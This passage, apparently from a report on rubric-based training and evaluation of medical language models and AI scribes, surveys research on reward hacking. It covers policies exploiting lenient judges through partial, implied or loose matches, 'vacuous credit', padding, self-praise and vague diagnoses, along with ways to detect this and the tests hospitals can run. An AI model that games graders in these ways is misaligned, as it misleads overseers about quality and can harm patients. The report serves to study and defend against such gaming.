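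Like the claim-based rewards for visit notes, precision counts a wrong dose no more heavily than a wrong date. Whether a sentence counts as necessary also depends on the rubric. If nobody wrote a criterion for emergency care, the one sentence that could save Ann's life would count as padding. The training judge also wasn't especially good at recognising necessary sentences. Before the credit system was added, its judgments had a correlation of 0.53 with those of stronger models.

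### Making easy points less dependable

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but makes it harder for a model to rely on easy points. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, always leaving at least three criteria. The same shortened rubric applies to all answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable. A model that learns to begin every answer with a tidy summary, for instance, earns points for it only when a criterion about organisation remains.

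They trained on medical rubrics and tested on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 HealthBench questions with different criteria. The table gives average scores late in training, graded by a stronger judge than the one used for the reward.

| Model size | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
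| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

The gains are small, and nearly all the results come from single training runs. Dropout also hardly changed a model's best score during training, which for the largest model was 31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with half of it removed. The main benefit was a slower decline after that peak, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout.

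Some rubrics state the same requirement several times, so removing one criterion leaves its near-copies in place. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together. This added 0.8 points for the largest model and 2.8 for the mid-sized one, although it lowered the score in an earlier pair of runs with the mid-sized model.

They also tested the opposite strategy of giving more weight to the criteria that currently separate good answers from bad ones. Its late score was 27.0, lower than with no change. *RuACT* reported a small gain from a similar idea, as described in the previous section, so the evidence is mixed. A criterion can separate answers because some are better or because some use a shortcut, and in the second case the extra weight reinforces the shortcut.

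If dropout removes half of a clinical rubric's criteria at random, the one about emergency care will be missing about half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest never dropping certain criteria, but they haven't tested this.

### Making one criterion depend on another

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with a more specific case, in which an answer earns an easy point for a detail but leaves out what makes that detail useful. Telling Ann to mention ramipril to the emergency staff is good advice only if the answer also tells her to seek emergency care.

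Before training, a language model reads each rubric and links criteria that depend on each other. If an answer probably misses the first criterion, the second keeps only part of its value:

- 60% for a weak dependence
- 20% for a strong one
- nothing if the second criterion applies only when the first holds

With a single link, the credit for the second criterion is:

*credit* = *p* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *λ*)

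*p* is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer meets the second criterion, *q* is the same estimate for the first, and *λ* is the share of credit kept if the first is missed. Suppose the judge estimates a 90% chance that an answer tells Ann to mention ramipril, but only a 10% chance that it sends her to emergency care. With a strong dependence (*λ* = 0.2), the credit is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A plain sum would use the full 0.9.

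This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 56.7 to 62.9. Linking the criteria at random gave 55.8, so the gain didn't come just from reducing credit. But the model was trained on HealthBench rubrics and tested on new questions with other HealthBench rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this kind of coverage score rose while the held-out score fell sharply.

A small human evaluation gave more reassuring results. In 250 blind comparisons across medicine, law and writing, raters preferred the new method's answers in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical content was correct.

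*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of rubric points with a statistical model of the kind used to score exams. The model estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of met and missed criteria, so two answers with the same number of points can receive different rewards. Training with these rewards raised scores on hard medical and science criteria by 2.8 to 5.6 points compared with training on the sum. This addresses the problem of easy and hard criteria earning equal points, but a criterion that is hard to meet isn't necessarily important to the patient.

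Lv and colleagues also tried a strict version of their links, in which missing the first criterion removed all credit for the second. This version scored 54.6 on HealthBench, lower than the plain sum. They suggest that one mistaken verdict on the first criterion can remove credit that the answer deserved elsewhere. ProRubric's strict groups did better than a sum, but its partial-credit version did equally well, so neither study gives much reason to make a training reward all-or-nothing. A hospital can still reject any note with a wrong dose, because that verdict doesn't have to serve as a training signal.

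## When training exploits a lenient judge

Compensation can occur even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. A lenient judge creates a separate problem by crediting criteria that the answer doesn't meet.

Suppose the chatbot tells Ann Reeve that swollen lips "can sometimes need medical attention", and the judge counts this as telling her to seek emergency care. In an audit, that mistake inflates one answer's score, but in training it also makes similar answers more likely, and the judge then rewards those too. Mistakes on heavily weighted criteria add more reward. The emergency criterion carries 10 of the 25 points in Ann's rubric, so one false pass adds 0.4.

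### The same training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap to run, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers but played no part in training.

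Before training, the team compared both judges with the panel's majority vote on the model's medical answers. The table gives the results as shares of all criteria.

| Judge | Agreed with the panel | Passed what the panel failed | Failed what the panel passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

Training can multiply a judge's mistakes, even if the judge wrongly passes only one criterion in ten. To measure this, the team compared the policy's answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They counted a criterion as "newly credited" if the training judge failed it at one check and passed it at the next.

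*exploitation rate* = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 13 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

With the weak judge, the rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and ranged from 19% to 28% with the strong one. Using a larger policy didn't help. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

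The exploitation rate is a share, so it can rise because the policy exploits more mistakes or because it runs out of real improvements. The panel's scores help distinguish the two. On the medical questions, the panel's score rose from 24.6 to 37.9 by step 250, so the policy did improve at first. Later training made its answers slightly worse by the panel's standard, with the score slipping to 36.0 by step 450, even though the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

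The panel can also be wrong. When the team compared each judge's marks with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 on a 100-point measure of agreement, the strong training judge scored 80.2, and the weak one scored 76.3. By this measure the strong judge was as good as the panel, so some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes or fair disagreement. The contrast between the two training judges is more reliable than either rate, although the team ran each configuration only once.

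### Three kinds of judging mistake

The four main runs produced 53,447 credits that were false by the panel's standard. Language models read the judges' explanations for each one and sorted them into three groups. The shares in the table are from the study, and the examples are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the text says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Identifies the patient by name and date of birth | "Ann Reeve", with no date of birth |
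| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Tells the patient to stop taking ramipril | "Ramipril can cause this kind of swelling" |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | Gives the dose as ramipril 2.5 mg once daily | "Start ramipril 25 mg once daily" |

Most mistakes of the first kind involved a criterion with two requirements where the answer met only one. The grading instructions required the judge to fail any criterion that the answer didn't fully meet, so a clear instruction evidently isn't enough to prevent these mistakes.

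Rubric criteria often combine several requirements. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a model flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related medical benchmark, as compound. Splitting compound criteria into equally weighted parts changed scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations but didn't change the ranking of the six models tested.

Splitting a criterion makes the judge's task easier, but it can again let credit for one part offset a serious error in another. If "right drug at the right dose" becomes two criteria, a note with the right drug and a tenfold overdose earns half the points. It would be safer to have the judge mark the two parts separately and have the program award the points only if both pass.

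In about half of the second group, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. In the rest, the answer didn't state the main claim, and the judge inferred it. A doctor who was told that ramipril can cause swelling would know to stop it, but Ann might take her next tablet after being told the same thing.

In most cases in the third group, the judge checked only whether the text was about the right subject. The overdose in the table could pass such a check because the drug and the frequency match. In the other cases, the judge accepted a related idea as equivalent. For example, it might accept an answer that called Ann's swelling an allergy when the criterion required the answer to name a side effect of ramipril.

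The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy was therefore exploiting ordinary mistakes more often rather than discovering an unusual trick. A developer could find many of these weaknesses by checking the judge on ordinary answers before training.

### Why a better judge was not enough

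Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel compare the untrained model's medical answers with those of the policy trained under the strong judge. The panel judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
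|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these ratings may have favoured the untrained model. They told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the trained model, whose answers had nearly tripled in length. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

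The team's explanation is that the rubrics lacked criteria for what had gone wrong. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements, which carried about half the weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

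Answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria also tended to include more false statements (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of statements that were false was unrelated to how many of these criteria they met. The extra errors seem to come mainly from the answers containing more statements.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rival explanation, that the problem comes from adding up the criteria. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost quality. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, describes a similar comparison. Scoring each criterion separately produced final answers about twice as long as those produced by giving one overall score, and the answers met 89.6% of the positive criteria instead of 72.9%. A possible reason is that further detail eventually stops raising an overall score,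 while a sum rises with each additional criterion met.

The first explanation also has support from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where adding one criterion about answering the question and staying in scope helped about as much as regrouping did. But more criteria are not always better. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested how well medical rubrics separate original answers from versions with hallucinations. On HealthBench, rubrics with more criteria did better at first, and then the benefit levelled off. Adding another criterion about what an answer should mention won't help detect an invented drug.

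The two explanations are compatible, because padding raises the score most when the criteria are summed and none of them penalises it. Neither change restored the untrained model's quality, so neither explanation looks complete.

Leniency may explain some of the remaining damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a judge from the same family as the training judge on the clinicians' held-out criteria. Before training, the same-family judge passed the policy's answers where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them on about a quarter of these criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half. The policy had never trained on these criteria, so it seems to have learned a way of writing that one family of judges accepts too easily.

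### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive judges throughout training costs a lot. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a warning signal, the self-internalization gap, that requires no judge:

1. Show the policy a question and its rubric, and have it write ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in view.
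3. Calculate it again for the same answers with the rubric hidden.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write what it would write with the rubric, even when it can't see the rubric.

Those answers are a useful target because even the untrained model does well when it can see the rubric. On the medical questions, the panel scored the model 75% with the rubric and 25% without it.

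In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, both stopped improving or got worse partway through training, while the training reward showed no sign of this. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score.

The signal shows whether the policy is still learning the rubric's criteria, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the final check. Yet when the panel compared answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's to the trained policy's.

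### Credit for content that is missing

Some false credits go to answers that omit the required content entirely. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit". In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it.

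To see how much the judges relied on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two versions of each answer, one with everything that met the criterion deleted and one with only general statements that didn't meet it deleted. The table shows how often the judges still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
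|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content behind, some of this credit was deserved and the middle column is too high. But such traces would have to be very common to explain these figures. The result also fits earlier evidence that judges overlook omissions in clinical notes.

One such mistake can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose seven answers to Ann's question score 0.5 and the eighth scores 0.6, but 0.2 of that is credit for asking about her breathing, which the answer never did. The eighth answer scores above the average, so training makes it more likely. Without the false credit, it would score 0.4, below the average, and training would make it less likely.

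MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's training method, asks the judge for three scores per criterion, each from 0 to 1, and uses the lowest:

*credit* = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the criterion, coverage measures whether it contains the required information or action, and support measures whether the evidence backs it up. If a note leaves out the dose, low coverage should limit the credit even if the judge is generous about satisfaction. If the note gives 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg, it covers the dose but should fail on satisfaction and support.

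The method also rewrites vague criteria during training. "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method keeps a revision only if the new wording brings the judge's decisions closer to those of a stronger panel and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. When training on HealthBench, it revised 45.2% of the criteria.

Another check uses a multiple-choice test instead of the judge. A small model reads only the policy's answer, then takes a test on the facts that answer should contain. Fan and Yoon discard any question the small model can answer without reading the text. For Ann's note, one question might be which dose of ramipril the doctor chose. A note that says "ramipril started" wouldn't help the small model answer, and one that says "25 mg" would lead it to the wrong option.

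The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with MetaRubric scored 13.0 on HealthBench-Hard, a gain of 2.5 points. Removing the coverage and support checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, so they may explain about half of the gain. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.3 without any of these additions. Each result comes from a single training run, and differences this small could be due to chance.

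### Which mistakes training finds first

Training may exploit a weakness other than the judge's worst one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted the first exploited weakness by multiplying how often the policy already produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

Suppose a criterion requires a note to state the dose, and the judge wrongly passes 60% of notes that say "low-dose ramipril" and 90% of those that say "dose as discussed". If the policy writes the first phrase in 5% of its notes and the second in 0.1%, 1,000 notes will receive about 30 false credits for the first phrase and one for the second, so training has far more chances to reinforce "low-dose ramipril".

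The evidence comes from mathematics, and the researchers had deliberately taught the policy the patterns beforehand. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first exploited pattern had the highest product, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. Difficulty may matter less with a clinical rubric, because it gives partial credit for many things.

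In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the question with medical rubrics by planting a known bias in the reward. One judge scored each answer normally from 0 to 1. A second judge checked for a single irrelevant feature, and answers that had it received an extra 0.5. The team recorded the two scores separately, so it could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

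| Feature that earned the bonus | Exploitation began at step | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Warm wishes or reassurance | 68 | 43.2 |
| A closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" | 91 | 44.4 |
| Praise for its own answer | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8. A fourth bonus, for a rigid format, had no effect on HealthBench during training, probably because the policy rarely wrote medical answers in that format.

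Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a bias sooner when the rewarded feature is common in good answers. In the first 60 steps, warm closings were about equally common in good and poor answers, while self-praise was more common in poor ones. Normal training would at first have discouraged self-praise, which may explain why the policy took so long to start exploiting the bias toward it. Self-praise then did the most damage, taking the score well below the untrained model's, and a developer who checked only the first few hundred steps would have missed this.

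Real leniency is less regular than a fixed bonus, so these step counts don't predict when exploitation will begin elsewhere. But the planted bias gave the team a known starting point for testing detection. They built an AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training without seeing the separate scores. Its estimates for the three medical runs were within seven steps of the reference points. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step by itself missed all three. Every run in this test contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

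### Vague and far-fetched diagnoses

Exploitation can also appear without a planted bias. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a small model on 959 pathology cases. It listed up to ten possible diagnoses, most likely first, and requested further tests. A larger model judged whether any diagnosis on the list matched the real one. A match in position *i* of a list of *n* diagnoses earned:

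*reward* = e^(−*i*/τ) / Σ e^(−*j*/τ), with the sum running from *j* = 1 to *n*

The setting τ controls how much a long list or a low position lowers the score. It was 0.8 for the first list in each case. At that setting, a correct diagnosis in first place scores 0.73 in a list of three and 0.71 in a list of ten, so seven extra guesses reduce the score by only 0.02.

The policy learned to add rare diseases to every case, including diseases that the patient's sex ruled out, because wrong guesses were penalized so lightly. The judge wasn't necessarily at fault, since a rare disease would occasionally be the right answer.

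The policy also learned to give diagnoses broad enough to match many diseases, which did exploit the judge's leniency. "Vascular tumour" correctly describes Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that forms abnormal blood vessels, but a doctor couldn't choose a treatment from that description.

Hua and colleagues changed the judge's instructions to catch both tricks. If a listed diagnosis contradicts the real one or basic medical knowledge, the list earns nothing for a correct diagnosis and loses 0.3 points. They also gave the judge the alternatives that doctors considered in the original case, so that it could catch vague answers. If the doctors considered Kaposi sarcoma, angiosarcoma and haemangioma, "vascular tumour" matches all three and receives the same penalty. Only 384 of the training cases included these alternatives.

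After training, the model included the right diagnosis in its first list in 64.8% of test cases, compared with 49.3% for an untrained model more than four times its size. Three models that hadn't served as the training judge scored the results, and a human expert found a similar gain on 50 cases. The researchers didn't test the penalty separately, so its contribution is unclear.

It didn't eliminate vague answers. In one published example, a 96-year-old woman had an eyelid growth that proved to be Kaposi sarcoma. The trained model's first list left that out but included "metastatic tumor", "metastatic epithelial tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is benign and doesn't spread.

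## Testing a clinical model that may have been trained on the rubric

A hospital that buys an AI scribe or a medical chatbot usually can't find out which rubrics the vendor used in training. HealthBench's rubrics are public, and a vendor may have trained on a private rubric that closely resembles the hospital's own. The safest approach is to assume the vendor trained on every rubric it could have seen, and to add tests that such training wouldn't help the model pass.

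### Criteria the developer has never seen

A high score on a rubric the model may have seen in training may mean only that it has learned to satisfy that rubric. To check, clinicians who had no part in the product can write new criteria for the same cases. They should do so before reading the model's answers and without seeing the original rubric, or they may copy its gaps. Their criteria should test the decision that matters in each case. When Ann Reeve asks about her swollen lips, for example, they should require an answer that sends her to emergency care in its opening lines and contains nothing that might persuade her to wait.

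The evaluator then scores two versions of the model on both rubrics, ideally from before and after rubric training, though a buyer will usually have to use the previous and current releases. If the score on the familiar rubric rises while the score on the new criteria falls, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model has probably learned to collect points without writing better notes. A gap of a few points means little, because two clinicians' rubrics often rank the same notes differently.

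In *AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Liao and Chen advise evaluators to choose their measures and pass marks in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering ones afterwards. New criteria lose their value once the vendor knows them. A hospital should therefore give the vendor the scores but keep the criteria private, and replace any that it has to disclose.

### Blind comparison without a rubric

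New criteria catch only the problems that someone thought to write down. A clinician who compares two whole notes may notice that one is exhausting to read, even if no criterion covers that.

The evaluator gives the clinician the transcript and two notes on the same consultation, in random order and without their sources. The clinician says which note they would rather sign, and why. Language models can make the same comparison more cheaply, but Liao and Chen warn that the models may favour longer text, a polished style or their own output.

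The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that publishes guidance on medical AI, sets a reference point in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* that clinicians should prefer the AI's summary to a clinician's in more than half of blind comparisons. Small samples can't show this reliably. If clinicians prefer the AI's summary in 60 of 100 comparisons, the true share could be from about 50% to 70%, so a result of 55 out of 100 would not be convincing.

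CHAI also warns against using preference as a stand-in for correctness or safety. A clinician may well prefer the more readable of two notes without noticing that it has the wrong dose.

### Edits that should change the score

Before trusting a score, an evaluator should check that serious errors lower it. If deleting the most important advice from a response barely changes the score, a high score is poor evidence that the advice is there.

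The method is to take a text that clinicians agree is good, make one change, and score both versions with the same judge. The table shows this for a correct version of Ann Reeve's note, using the 16-point example rubric and assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

| Edit | What should happen | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a line without changing its meaning | No change | 16 |
| Change "Ann" to "Joan" | The note fails | 11 |
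| Change 2.5 mg to 25 mg | The note fails | 11 |
| Delete the kidney test | A clear fall | 15 |
| Add two paragraphs of accurate but irrelevant history | No rise | 16 |
| Hide the kidney test in the middle of those paragraphs | A clear fall | 16 |

The rubric handles the wrong name and the wrong dose well if the pass mark is above 11. But it deducts only one point for losing the kidney test and nothing for hiding it. The evaluator can fix both faults before testing any model.

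A real judge also makes mistakes, so the evaluator should repeat each edit on several dozen texts. The reworded copies show how much the score varies by chance. The weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would have failed this test on both the filler and the deleted advice.

Evaluators can also plant errors in what the scribe hears. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 known mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other 12. Both repeated most of the mistakes in interpreting the patient's words (8 and 10 out of 10), but few of those in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). This may be because the scribes could use the clinician's original words. A hospital that relies on interpreters would learn little about this risk from consultations entirely in English.

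### Scores adjusted for length

Some developers now adjust scores to correct for filler. According to LLM Reference's *HealthBench* page, which tracks published results, OpenAI's 2026 report on a preview of GPT-5.6 gives a raw HealthBench score of 55.6 and a length-adjusted score of 57.0, with answers averaging 1,764 characters.

The adjustment can also lower a score. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Terra had a raw score of 62.4, with answers averaging 3,618 characters. LLM Reference ranks it second by adjusted score, behind a model with 60.5, so the adjustment must have lowered its score by at least 1.9 points. The site also warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on this benchmark aren't comparable.

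Length adjustment reduces the points a model gains from padding, but it applies equally to necessary explanation. A short answer that omits the advice to call an ambulance gets the same adjustment as an equally short one that starts with it. A buyer should therefore ask for the raw score, the adjusted score and the average length.

For notes, CHAI recommends reporting the change in length:

*length change* = (words in AI note − words in clinician's note) / words in clinician's note

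If Ann's doctor would have written 300 words and the scribe writes 420, the note is 40% longer. CHAI sets no limit, but advises a closer look at large increases, especially if clinicians find the notes less concise or the extra text doesn't make them more complete or correct.

### Fresh cases in front of the evaluator

A vendor that tests its own product unobserved, as Ontario's did, can submit the best of several notes or correct one by hand. The model may also have been trained on the test cases. Playing new recordings while the evaluator watches prevents all three problems.

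*Scaling Up* (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026) reports that Ontario's auditor has recommended mandatory live demonstrations. Canada Health Infoway, whose national programme offers scribe licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, included live demonstrations when it chose its vendors.

The evaluator should use recordings that nobody outside the test team has heard, test the version and settings that customers get, and save the first output. Running some cases several times shows how much the notes vary, as long as the evaluator counts every run.

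A live demonstration can cover only a few cases, but once the hospital has its own account, it can run hundreds more without the vendor present. It should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, because the earlier results may no longer apply. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the UK medicines and devices regulator, advises health service leaders to secure contract terms that let them address performance and audit compliance, including when the AI model is updated.

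### Counting critical errors by class

The results should include the number of critical errors of each type as well as a total score, because a good average can hide critical errors. Readers can also use the counts to estimate how common each type of error could be in future notes.

An invented report on 600 notes might look like this:

| Result | Notes affected | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
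| Wrong patient | 0 | 0.5% |
| Wrong drug or dose | 3 | 1.3% |
| Missing safety advice | 9 | 2.6% |
| **Average score** | **95%** | |

CHAI recommends two similar measures, the number of errors per case that could cause moderate or severe harm and the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error. Both are useful because twelve errors in one note call for a different response than one error in each of twelve notes.

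CHAI's reference point for errors per case is 3.0, which comes from a test of scribes on simulated visits. CHAI expects a new product's drafts to have well below that number before the product goes into use. This standard is lenient, because a product that made one potentially harmful error in every note would meet it. CHAI is much stricter about finished notes, where a single such error should prompt a safety review.

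### How many notes a safety claim needs

Finding no critical errors doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. Suppose a scribe makes a critical error in a share *p* of its notes. The chance of finding none in *n* notes is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

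*upper limit* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean notes, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. The evaluator can say that the error rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is below 1 in 1,000. A scribe that made a critical error in 1 note in 1,000 would have a 74% chance of producing 300 clean notes. A limit of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean notes.

At a hospital that writes 100,000 notes a year, "below 1%" still allows up to 1,000 notes with a critical error, while "below 1 in 1,000" allows up to 100.

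Each error found raises the number of notes required.

| Critical errors found | Upper limit | Notes needed for "below 1%" | Notes needed for "below 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |

The evaluator should choose *n*, the number of notes, before starting. Someone who finds an error in the first 300 notes and keeps adding notes until the result looks good will get a limit that is too low.

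The formula also assumes that the notes are independent and resemble the ones the scribe will write in practice. Running 10 recordings 30 times each doesn't produce 300 independent notes, because a scribe that handles a recording well once will probably do so again. For very small samples, the exact calculation is better than 3/*n*. A product that made no errors on two recordings, the number Ontario used, could still make errors in up to 78% of consultations.

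Finally, the formula assumes that the judge catches every error. If it catches only a share *s*, the limit becomes:

*upper limit* ≈ 3/(*n* × *s*)

The fact-by-fact check that Fox and colleagues tested caught 24.6% of omissions. If it found none in 300 notes, the evaluator could claim only that fewer than about 4% of notes had an omission. The evaluator can estimate the share of errors a judge catches by planting known errors and counting how many it finds, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

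### An identity test

Ordinary test recordings may never include anything that could lead an AI scribe to mix up patients. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found omissions in all six but no errors in names.

Scribes seem to be less reliable when several people are in the room, as well as when recordings are unclear. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 38% of the 141 who used AI scribes reported more errors when several patients or carers were present. Scribes can also get details such as dates of birth wrong. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record medication histories. It got only 46 of 2,160 details wrong, but nine of those were dates of birth and one was a name.

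An identity test should therefore include cases that invite these mistakes, along with ordinary ones.

| Case | Right behaviour | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A cough covers the patient's name, and the scribe has no access to the record | Writes "name unclear in recording" | Invents a name |
| Ann's sister Joan asks about her own tablets during Ann's visit | Keeps Joan's tablets out of Ann's medication list, and flags any remark it can't assign | Lists Joan's tablets as Ann's |
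| Joan's chart is open, but the doctor greets the patient as Ann | Holds the note and asks whose it is | Files the note under Joan |
| Ann mentions her mother's penicillin allergy | Records it as the mother's or leaves it out | Lists it as Ann's |
| The name is clear and matches the record | Names Ann without a warning | Leaves a blank or raises a needless query |

In the first four cases, a scribe that doesn't know who the patient is, or who a fact is about, should flag the problem and let the doctor resolve it. The last case tests whether the scribe flags everything. If warnings appear on most ordinary notes, doctors will soon dismiss them without reading them.

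Leaving out the mother's allergy isn't necessarily an error. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* asks clinicians to judge whether information about another person belongs in the record, and to remove it if it doesn't.

The third case requires a scribe connected to a test copy of the record system. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes integration with the patient record as essential, partly because it helps put notes in the right record and removes the need to copy and paste. The hospital still has to test that connection, because the wrong chart may be open.

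The whole test has 300 recordings, 60 different ones for each case. If the scribe never invents a name in the 60 recordings where a name is inaudible, its failure rate on such recordings is probably below 5%. If the hospital also knows that a name is inaudible in 1 consultation in 50, then invented names from this cause would affect fewer than 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, of all notes. Establishing the same limit with ordinary consultations would take about 3,000 of them.

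This shortcut works only if the staged recordings resemble real ones and the hospital can roughly estimate how often the situation arises. It also misses identity errors whose causes nobody thought to include.

### What official guidance requires

British guidance makes hospitals and clinics responsible for most of this testing. In July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* which scribes count as medical devices. A scribe counts if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves notes and orders tests without review, but not if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. An ordinary summarising scribe also becomes a medical device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

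The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* criticises the decision as a departure from earlier NHS guidance, under which suppliers needed a basic device registration to join the national registry. In *Who audits the AI scribe?* (2026), Alex Fairweather, a consultant on healthcare AI, points out that the decision also leaves most scribe makers with no legal duty to monitor their products after sale.

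NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in October 2026, but a listing is no substitute for testing, because NHS England left all assurance to the local organisation. Its guidance tells organisations to audit notes continually, to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and to have users approve every output.

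Fairweather observes that nobody specifies how many notes to check, how often, against what source, or what error rate is acceptable. The most specific British advice on auditing notes is from 2011 and uses ten sets of notes as its example. If none of the ten contains a critical error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 26%. These audits were also designed to check whether a note is dated, signed and complete, and a fabricated note can easily be all three.

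Auditors also need something to check the note against. NHS England suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the note. Fairweather notes that organisations may keep recordings to monitor safety and accuracy. A hospital that plans to audit its scribe should therefore decide which recordings to keep, and tell patients, before deleting any.

NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says more guidance is due in 2026 and 2027. NHS England has also drafted 15 measures for suppliers, which it calls initial, including rates of fabrication and omission.

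### How many errors clinicians catch

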